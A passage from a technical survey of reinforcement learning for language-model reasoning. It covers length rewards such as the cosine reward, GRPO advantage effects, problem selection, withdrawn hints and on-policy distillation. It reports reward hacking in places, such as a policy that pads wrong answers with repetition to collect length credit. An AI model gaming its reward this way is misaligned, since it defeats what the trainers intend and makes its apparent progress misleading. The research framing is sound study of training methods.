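| `efficiency_vs_accuracy` | 0.059 |
| `thinking_no_answer_leak` | 0.105 |
| `thinking_length_range` | 0.172 |

Ahmadi and colleagues blame large penalties that applied whether or not the answer was right and dominated the updates before the policy had learned a better behavior. In another run, which supports this explanation, they added five randomly chosen functions at once, including `efficiency_vs_accuracy`, and F1 fell to 0.047 even though they kept the correctness reward.

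However, the best function also ignored correctness. It gave 3 points for at least three non-blank lines of reasoning, and it raised F1 to 0.787 and accuracy from 43.8% to 64.9%. The trained policy wrote about six lines on average, even though the bonus seems easy to exploit, and its right answers had more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones. Capping the bonus at 3 points probably helped, because once a policy always writes at least three lines, every rollout earns the same bonus and only the other rewards distinguish them.

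The reported scores are probably too high, because Ahmadi and colleagues chose the best functions using the same test questions used to compute those scores. The failures are far too large for this to explain.

### Length that runs to the limit

Responses can shrink or grow during training under a correctness reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shortened a model's responses until almost no reasoning was left. Responses grew without limit under the paper's rubric-based reward when there was no length penalty.

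Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions from a stronger model, then trained them using PPO with a reward for correctness alone and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Both models wrote longer solutions until many hit the limit before reaching an answer, and accuracy fell. The share of unfinished solutions leveled off below 100% because an unfinished solution gets no reward, which makes the limit act as a length penalty.

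Their remedy, the *cosine reward*, varies smoothly with the length $L$ of the response:

$$R=r_L+\frac{r_0-r_L}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward at zero length and $r_L$ is the reward at the limit $L_{\max}$. Both have separate values for right and wrong answers. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, and a short right answer earns more than a long one. Short wrong answers lose the most, because Yeo and colleagues wanted the policy to think longer when it was unlikely to be right. Reaching the limit brings a separate penalty.

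Suppose the reward for a right answer falls from 1 to 0.5 as the response grows to a limit of 16,000 tokens, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −1 to 0. Going from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens then lowers a right answer's reward from 0.93 to 0.57 and raises a wrong answer's from −0.85 to −0.15.

With the cosine reward, response length and training accuracy were much steadier, and the Llama model scored higher on benchmarks. The Qwen model's average over four benchmarks rose from 47.3% to 49.7%. Yeo and colleagues give no comparable figure for a correctness reward from the same starting point, because the run with that reward collapsed.

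The policy eventually exploited the credit for long wrong answers. On hard questions it repeated itself to lengthen its answers, and it used the word "alternatively", a sign of trying another approach, less often. The pressure to write more was strongest when accuracy was low, since most rollouts then earn the reward for wrong answers. A penalty for repeated phrases made responses shorter and improved benchmark results. The penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than as a single deduction for the whole response.

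Small changes to the cosine reward could also undo its benefits. When the reward for right answers increased with length, responses grew sharply longer. Lowering the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones also made responses longer, which Yeo and colleagues interpret as learned caution about committing to an answer.

### Whether longer wrong answers are worth rewarding

Work over the next year and a half casts doubt on rewarding wrong answers for length. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reused the cosine reward for a medical model, saw length rise gradually, and took this as a sign of more thorough reasoning. The rise alone is weak evidence of that, because the reward directly favors length.

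*Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem and found that shorter responses were usually more likely to be correct. Long responses tended to follow an early mistake, and generating more tokens rarely led them to the right answer. For most wrong responses, continuing from the first 20% succeeded noticeably less often than starting again. This suggests that a policy gains little by continuing once it has gone wrong. It doesn't prove that long reasoning is harmful, because a mistake can cause the length instead of the other way round.

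*ERR+* (2026) reverses the cosine reward's treatment of wrong answers. It compares each response with the average length in its group and gives right answers a bonus for being shorter or a penalty for being longer. Wrong answers can get the penalty but not the bonus, so filling space after a mistake lowers the reward and giving up early doesn't raise it.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sets the length reward separately for each question. It splits a group of rollouts into a shorter and a longer half, then rewards shorter responses if the shorter half is more accurate and longer responses if the longer half is. This avoids assuming that one direction is always better, but the comparison is noisy. With eight rollouts and a success rate of 50%, the halves would differ in accuracy 73% of the time even if length had no effect.

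There is probably no single best length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained three models with several length penalties at different strengths. As average length increased, the accuracy of individual samples first rose and then fell. The policy's most common answer kept improving, but its samples scattered more widely around that answer. The best penalty strength depended on the model and the method, so a developer who copies another team's setting may get outputs that are too short or too long for the best accuracy.

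### Penalizing right answers for being long

The simplest length penalty gives a right answer of length $L$ a reward of $1-\gamma L$ and a wrong answer 0. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) warns that combining such a penalty with the correctness reward often lowers performance. GRPO's normalization is one likely reason. If all eight answers in a group are right and one is 1% longer than the rest, the longer one gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer.

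The loss of accuracy can be hard to see in an average. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty on the length of the whole response. Average length over six benchmarks fell from 9,988 to 5,146 tokens, and average accuracy barely changed, from 42.3% to 42.6%. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 83.4% to 79.5%. These comparisons are with the model before reinforcement learning, which would normally have raised accuracy, so the penalty may have reduced accuracy by more than these figures show.

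The same paper reports better results from penalizing individual steps. With correctness and step rewards but no length penalty, the model averaged 45.7% accuracy and 6,613 tokens. An adaptive penalty on each step cut the average to 4,367 tokens, with 46.5% accuracy.

Vollmer found a way for a length reward to do harm even when the trainer does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The reward was 1 for a right answer no longer than the median right answer in its group, 0.5 for a longer right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every right answer earned more than every wrong one. But once most of the group is right, 0.5 is below average. These are the advantages in a group of eight, before scaling:

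| Right answers out of 8 | Short right answer | Long right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.81 | +0.31 | −0.19 |
| 4 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 6 | +0.44 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| 8 | +0.25 | −0.25 | – |

In general, let $\lambda$ be the deduction for a long answer, $q$ the share of right answers that count as short, and $p$ the share of the group that is right. Long right answers have a negative advantage when

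$$p>\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda(1-q)}$$

With $\lambda=q=\tfrac12$, the threshold is two thirds.

On an easy problem, the group contains shorter right answers for the policy to learn from. Because the policy uses the same weights for every problem, it may then also reason briefly on problems that need more reasoning. Vollmer believes this happened to Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model. Between updates 50 and 78 of a run on mathematics and science, its score fell from 42% to 24% on the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and from 41% to 34% on GPQA-Diamond. The average success rate in training had passed 56.7%, so many groups were above the threshold.

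The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The drop on HMMT is six problems, and the run also had a limit of about 1,240 tokens by then. Vollmer argues that short responses were not the cause, because the model had done well at update 40 with a median response length of about 1,100 tokens on GPQA-Diamond.

An earlier stage of the same project shows that the choice of problems also matters. About three quarters of its training prompts were formatting and tool-calling tasks, which need little reasoning, and none were science questions. Rewarding brevity on this mixture raised instruction-following from 71% to 84%, but AIME accuracy fell from 60% to 40%, with responses about one-sixth as long, and GPQA-Diamond accuracy fell from 52% to 43%. Vollmer released the version of Logos from before reinforcement learning.

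To address this, Vollmer sets any negative advantage for a correct answer to zero. The update still makes short correct answers more likely and wrong answers less likely, but it no longer makes a correct answer less likely for being long. Three later runs, specializing in code, general knowledge and tool use, trained with this change. Vollmer did not repeat the mathematics and science run, so there is no direct test of whether the change would have prevented its decline.

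## Getting a signal from hard problems without shaping the reward

Length bonuses, format points and step scores reward the policy for something besides a right answer. A trainer can avoid this by keeping the reward unchanged and instead changing which problems the policy trains on, giving it part of a solution, or having another model score its tokens. These methods also take compute and can bias training, but a shaping term is worth adding only if it works better than they do.

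### Replacing uniform groups

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses *dynamic sampling*. The trainer generates a group of rollouts for each problem and discards groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. It keeps sampling new problems until it has a full batch of mixed groups, so every update uses the same number of useful groups.

Discarding a uniform group loses no training signal, because the group contributes nothing to the update, but replacing it requires generating more rollouts. If a share $q$ of groups is uniform, the trainer has to generate $1/(1-q)$ groups on average for each one it keeps. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Less, Learn More* that more than 35% of problems had no successful rollouts when they trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which makes this factor at least 1.5. For groups of eight rollouts on problems with a 1% success rate,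 it is about 13.

When Singh and colleagues counted the discarded tokens, small Qwen3 models trained with dynamic sampling ended 1.8 points below those trained with plain GRPO. Plain GRPO also generates useless groups, but it updates the policy without waiting for replacements.

### Predicting which problems are worth sampling

It takes less compute to avoid uniform groups before generating them. In each iteration, Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate problems and predicted the policy's success rate on each, using the same kind of simple critic they had tested for step rewards. They trained on the six problems whose predicted rates were nearest 50% and two others chosen at random. The predictions require one pass over the problem text and no generated tokens.

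At an equal number of tokens, this filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It made no significant difference on the other four models with the same pool of problems. At equal training time, these gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Choosing eight of the 24 candidates at random gave no gain, so the benefit came from which problems the filter chose. A simpler filter, which used the results of each problem's most recent group, gained 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

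The candidates' average predicted success was a better guide to where the filter helped than the increase in mixed groups, which is the usual explanation for such filters. Across different models and problem pools, the filter helped significantly in four of the five settings where this average was below 50% and in none of the seven where it was above. The filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting at the standard learning rate, but accuracy didn't rise most where that share rose most.

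Choosing the candidates with predicted success rates nearest 50% moves training toward easier problems when most candidates are hard, and toward harder ones when most are easy. Singh and colleagues tested aiming the filter at 25% instead. On the two models the filter had helped, accuracy was 2.8 and 1.0 points lower than with a target of 50%. One possible reason is that a mixed group on a hard problem often has a single success, which may be due to luck.

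Changing the learning rate can also produce similar gains. Doubling it for plain GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B raised accuracy by 1.9 points, which matched the filter's gain. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a learning rate that started at twice the usual value and fell to zero brought plain GRPO within 0.5 points of the filter. The filter mostly speeds up training, reaching plain GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens. When Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for twice as long, the filter's lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.5, and the remaining lead could be due to chance.

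### Giving hard problems more rollouts

A trainer can also move rollouts from easy problems to hard ones. Zhang and colleagues budget an average of 16 rollouts per problem and start with eight on each. If all eight fail, the policy generates two more at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out. The trainer then updates on one right and one wrong rollout. On average, this update points along the gradient of that problem's success rate, so the method changes how much each problem counts without changing what the policy learns to do.

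They also get an update from groups that remain uniform by replacing the mean-reward baseline with $(c+1)/(n+2)$, where $c$ of $n$ rollouts succeed. In a group of eight failures, this baseline is 0.1, so each rollout gets a small penalty. The change adds little to the average signal. Before any rescaling, the average update over groups of eight is 9/10 of the true gradient with this baseline and 7/8 with the group mean.

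For the same number of rollouts, the method cut training compute by about 48% and slightly improved accuracy. Most of the saving probably comes from another part of the method, which drops many rollouts before the update. The trainer used an average of 4.6 rollouts per problem, compared with 16 for GRPO.

### How easy problems teach hard ones

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) proves that easy problems can determine whether a policy learns to reason at all. In the paper's task, the policy sees the links of two separate chains, each with $n$ points, and has to find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. At each step it writes a point, which may take it forward, back or across to the other chain. It stops when it reaches the end of either chain, and the reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one. A problem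 is easy if its starting point is near the end of the chain.

Suppose a share $c$ of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end. The policy then learns to step forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, from any starting point, in a time of at most the order of

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If every training problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the policy hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

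The policy fails to learn from problems that start far from the end because the result hardly depends on any one step, not because rewards are rare. On a problem that starts near the end, a single forward step can decide the result. An untrained policy that starts far from the end usually jumps between the chains before it stops, so it reaches the right end about half the time. Almost every group of eight would contain both successes and failures, and a filter that targets a 50% success rate would score these problems as ideal.

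The proof covers a one-layer linear transformer with exact gradients and a slight initial preference for moving forward. It also assumes no training problems of intermediate difficulty. In separate experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed most of these assumptions and saw the same pattern.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to find the value of a variable from a system of equations, using rewards for the final answer and format. They tested it on problems of complexity 15:

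| Complexity of the training problems | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15, equally mixed | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10, equally mixed | 91.6% |

The model in the last row never trained on a problem as hard as the test problems, yet it did far better than the model trained only on such problems. The hard-only model's training loss had leveled off, so more training probably wouldn't have helped it. Ran-Milo and colleagues also compared mixtures with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems. Easy problems still helped, so greater variety doesn't explain the difference. Training only on very easy problems also failed.

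The task suits this approach because hard problems need the same steps as easy ones, only more of them. Competition mathematics suits it less well because a hard problem may depend on an idea that no easier problem uses.

### Hints that the trainer withdraws

For a problem like that, the trainer can supply the idea. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO), reveal part of a reference solution and take it away as the policy improves:

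1. In the first pass through the training problems, the policy gets no hints.
2. If every unhinted attempt at a problem fails, the next pass reveals one more segment of its solution. If any attempt succeeds, the next pass hides one.
3. In later passes, the policy makes some attempts without the hint, which GRPO uses as usual, and some with it.
4. If a hinted attempt earns more than every unhinted one, the trainer fine-tunes the policy to write that attempt from the problem alone.

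The last step matters because the policy won't have hints when people use it. In a simulation, Phan and colleagues trained a policy with the full solution, including the answer, always provided. When they removed the solution, its accuracy on hard problems fell to 1%, the chance level. Plain GRPO solved none of the hard problems, while RGPO solved 99.5%.

The simulation also shows why the trainer has to check hinted attempts. The reference solutions were wrong on three of the eight difficult kinds of decision. Imitating them directly gave 12.8% accuracy on hard problems, and RGPO did about as badly when it kept hinted attempts without checking whether they had succeeded.

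### When a hinted attempt is worth more

Suppose the policy has made $K$ attempts without a hint and can make $k$ more, with or without one. Let $p$ be its success rate without the hint and $s$ its success rate with it. The probabilities of at least one success are

$$P_{\text{hint}}=1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^k,\qquad P_{\text{no hint}}=1-(1-p)^{K+k}$$

Both expressions contain $(1-p)^K$, so the hint helps exactly when $(1-s)^k<(1-p)^k$, or $s>p$. If $p$ is 1% and $s$ is 20%, four attempts with the hint and four without it have a 61% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 8% for eight attempts without it.

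This condition treats every right answer as equally useful, even one that the policy copied from the hint. Let $u$ be the share of hinted successes with reasoning that would work without the hint, and $v$ the share of unhinted successes with sound reasoning. For finding at least one useful success, the condition becomes

$$s\,u>p\,v$$

A longer hint usually raises $s$ but lowers $u$. If the hint is the complete solution, $s$ may be close to 1 and $u$ close to 0.

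Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested complete solutions as hints on 44 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 12 attempts. Its success rate in new attempts was 1.1% without the solution and 64.2% with it. In an audit of similar improvements across models of three sizes, a third closely reproduced the solution and only 45.7% were self-contained. Taking 45.7% as $u$, the useful success rate is about 29%, still far higher than 1.1%. For a problem that the policy already solves half the time, the same discount would make the hint worse than no hint.

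RGPO withdraws hints at about the right point. With four unhinted attempts per problem, hints tend to get longer while $p$ is below 16% and shorter once it is above. But RGPO accepts any right answer, however the policy found it. Phan and colleagues trained for only three passes, so their schedule can reveal half of a solution in the second pass and all of it in the third.

Despite this risk, RGPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on four mathematics benchmarks from 16.1% to 26.8%, while GRPO raised it to 19.7%. The best of six other methods that use hints or worked solutions reached 21.8%. The comparison with those six methods is fairer because plain GRPO had no access to reference solutions.

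### Putting two candidate answers in the prompt

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ZPPO; Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model to write the hints. When the policy solves a problem in fewer than half of its attempts, the trainer builds a new prompt that contains one correct solution from the stronger model and one wrong solution from the policy, in random order, with a note that one is right but no indication of which. Another prompt lists the policy's wrong answers, all labeled as wrong. The policy attempts both new prompts as well as the original, and GRPO updates it on all three groups.

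The policy never trains directly on the stronger model's text, so it doesn't have to imitate a style far from its own. However, it can get a right answer half the time by copying one of the two candidates at random, and it could learn to pick the better candidate without learning to solve the problem. The method therefore depends on whether what the policy learns carries over to prompts without candidates.

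The gains do seem to carry over to tests without candidates. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models on questions about images. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged 41.0% on 16 image benchmarks before training, 43.8% after GRPO and 50.3% after ZPPO. Part of the gain came from returning to hard problems until the policy could solve them at least half the time, which by itself raised GRPO's result to 45.5%. ZPPO also generates extra groups and solutions from a 27-billion-parameter model, so these scores overstate the improvement per unit of compute.

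### A teacher that scores every token

A stronger model can also score the policy's own attempts. In *on-policy distillation*, the policy, called the student, writes a rollout. A teacher model then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

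If the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 10%, the token's advantage is about −1.39. If the teacher gives it 80%, the advantage is about +0.69. Every token gets a score even if all attempts fail, and training requires neither a reference answer nor a finished solution.

This signal is dense, but the student does best on it by matching the teacher exactly, including the teacher's mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a student that treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which is easy to predict from the text before it.

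Imitation and correctness lead to the same policy only if the teacher is already the best policy for the reward. For the objective with a KL penalty from the start of this article, and a positive penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

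$$\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)=\beta\log Z(x)-\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the student, so moving the student closer to $\pi^*$ is the same as increasing the original objective. With any other teacher, the student optimizes a different objective.

Distillation can be very fast when a good teacher exists. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the Qwen3 technical report in which reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to produce the teacher, which is reasonable for a developer who already has one. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using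 on-policy distillation or a close variant.

A higher-scoring teacher does not always train a better student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and must offer abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), two teachers had nearly identical accuracy, but the student reached 58.96% with the ordinary teacher and 56.88% with the one that had learned to write shorter solutions.

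The teacher also has to judge text it would not have written. According to *PIVOT* (2026), after a student makes a mistake, the teacher often splits its probability between a correction, such as "Wait", and a continuation of the faulty reasoning, such as "So". In *Muted Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student learned from a teacher that used fewer tokens than the student did, yet the student's thinking became about twice as long per turn. The teacher tended to extend the student's partial thoughts instead of concluding them.

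### Training the teacher first

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, asked whether a developer with a limited set of checkable problems should use them to train the small model directly or to train a larger teacher. In the teacher-first version, they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, had the 1.7-billion-parameter student imitate its solutions, and then used on-policy distillation. These are the student's results:

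| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Distillation from the teacher before its GRPO training | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Distillation from the trained teacher | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| The same, without imitating its solutions first | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| Imitating the trained teacher's solutions only | 76.0% | 22.4% |

The second row shows that a larger teacher is not enough. When the teacher had not yet had its own reinforcement learning, its student did worse than a student trained directly with GRPO. The order was the same with Llama models. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 55.4% on MATH before the teacher's GRPO training and 62.1% after it, compared with 59.8% when the student itself was trained with GRPO.

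Exploration here still relies on the correctness reward, but the model doing it succeeds more often and so produces more mixed groups. The dense signal only passes on what that model has found. Sang and colleagues matched the number of labeled problems but not the compute, so a developer with plenty of problems and few GPUs might choose differently.

Correctness rewards also helped after distillation. When Sang and colleagues distilled with half the problems and then used GRPO on the other half, the student's MATH-500 score rose from 75.4% to 78.5%. Further training on problems the student had already seen raised the score to only 75.7%.

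### Adding a teacher only where every attempt fails

It seems natural to add the teacher's token scores to GRPO's advantages on every problem. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, compared this with GRPO alone and with their own method, which brings in the teacher only for groups where every rollout fails. In those groups, the method:

- weights the token scores by the teacher's own success rate on the problem
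- uses only tokens where the student is unsure or disagrees strongly with the teacher
- also trains the student on the teacher's correct solutions

These are average accuracies on four mathematics and two programming benchmarks:

| Student | Task | GRPO | GRPO and teacher everywhere | Teacher in failed groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 51.6% | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 64.9% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
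| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 27.4% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Programming | 60.0% | 64.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 71.6% | 79.0% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Programming | 51.9% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

Using the teacher everywhere helped a great deal with programming but not with mathematics. Using it only on failed groups worked best throughout. In a separate test of distillation alone, about 2,000 problems that the student always failed and the teacher always solved worked better than the full set of 57,000. A teacher seems most useful where the correctness reward provides no signal and the teacher is reliable. Part of the benefit may come from training on correct solutions, which doesn't require token scores.

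Han and colleagues also blame the failure of simple mixing on most token scores being negative. The average score at any point in a solution is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so it is never positive. But a constant offset cancels in the average update, as with any baseline, so the negative average should add noise more than bias.

A mismatch in gradient size may be more serious. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined a correctness reward with distillation from a teacher that could see the answer. In some settings, the reward's gradient was thousands of times as large as the distillation term's, so the policy could move away from the teacher even while training to match it. On GSM8K, training collapsed by step 500 under several ways of mixing the two signals.

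The two signals also pushed in opposite directions at about 40% of tokens. This is not necessarily a fault, because GRPO penalizes the correct steps in a failed rollout along with the mistake, and a useful teacher's signal should favor those correct steps.

### Using the same model as its own teacher

A developer without a stronger model can use *self-distillation*, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the solution. In theory, this could provide exactly the right credit. Suppose the teacher chose tokens as the policy would if it were certain to succeed. By Bayes' rule,

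$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},\text{success})=\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\frac{V(x,y_{\le t})}{V(x,y_{<t})}$$

where $V$ is the value of the partial solution. The token's score would be the logarithm of the ratio of values, which is positive exactly when the token makes success more likely. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) derives this ideal and shows that a teacher that has seen only a short answer falls short of it. Such a teacher may favor text that resembles the route to the answer it knows, whether or not the student could finish that route.

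Qiu and Agarwal tested whether a teacher given the full solution detects mistakes. When they asked it directly whether a faulty partial solution was correct so far, it detected the error in only 13% to 26% of cases. It was good at recovering from errors, but it may have done so by following the full solution.

They then compared teachers with and without the solution. Qwen3 models can think at length before answering or skip that stage, and the largest lasting gains came when a thinking teacher trained a student that did not think first. In this setup, students whose teachers lacked the solution scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher than students whose teachers had it, for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters respectively, although the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. The student was mostly learning to match, without the thinking stage, what the model could already do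 with it.

Self-distillation can also lower accuracy. In *CAST* (2026), by Li, Xue and colleagues, 300 updates of self-distillation lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 22.2% to 17.3%. GRPO left the average unchanged after the same number of updates, so the training settings may not have suited either method. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) suggests that a teacher model shown the solution tends to express little doubt, and that a student can reason less well when it learns to do the same.

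### What each approach needs and can distort

| Approach | What it needs | Main extra compute | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | Many problems | Discarded rollouts | Which problems count |
| Choosing problems by predicted success | Problems the policy sometimes solves | A pass over each candidate | Which problems count |
| Adding easy problems | Easy problems that use the same steps | Rollouts on easy problems | The balance between easy and hard skills |
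| Hints | Reference solutions or a stronger model | Hinted rollouts | The reasoning, if the policy copies |
| Stronger teacher | A better model, usually with the same tokens | The teacher's pass over each rollout, and its training | The goal, which becomes imitation |
| Self-distillation | Reference solutions | A second pass over each rollout | Expressions of doubt and checking |

Changing the mix of problems is the safest approach because it still rewards only correct answers. But it gives no signal on problems the policy never solves, unless easier problems first teach the necessary steps. Hints and teachers can provide a signal on those problems, but the trainer then has to check that the policy is learning to solve them rather than copying the hints or imitating the teacher.

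Few experiments compare these methods with dense rewards under the same budget, though Singh and colleagues come closest. With the same token budget on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the problem filter gained about as much as a critic used as a baseline, while rewards from sampled continuations did much worse than plain GRPO. The filter's pool included somewhat easier problems, so the results are too close to rank the filter against the critic. With equal training time, only the filter still outperformed plain GRPO.
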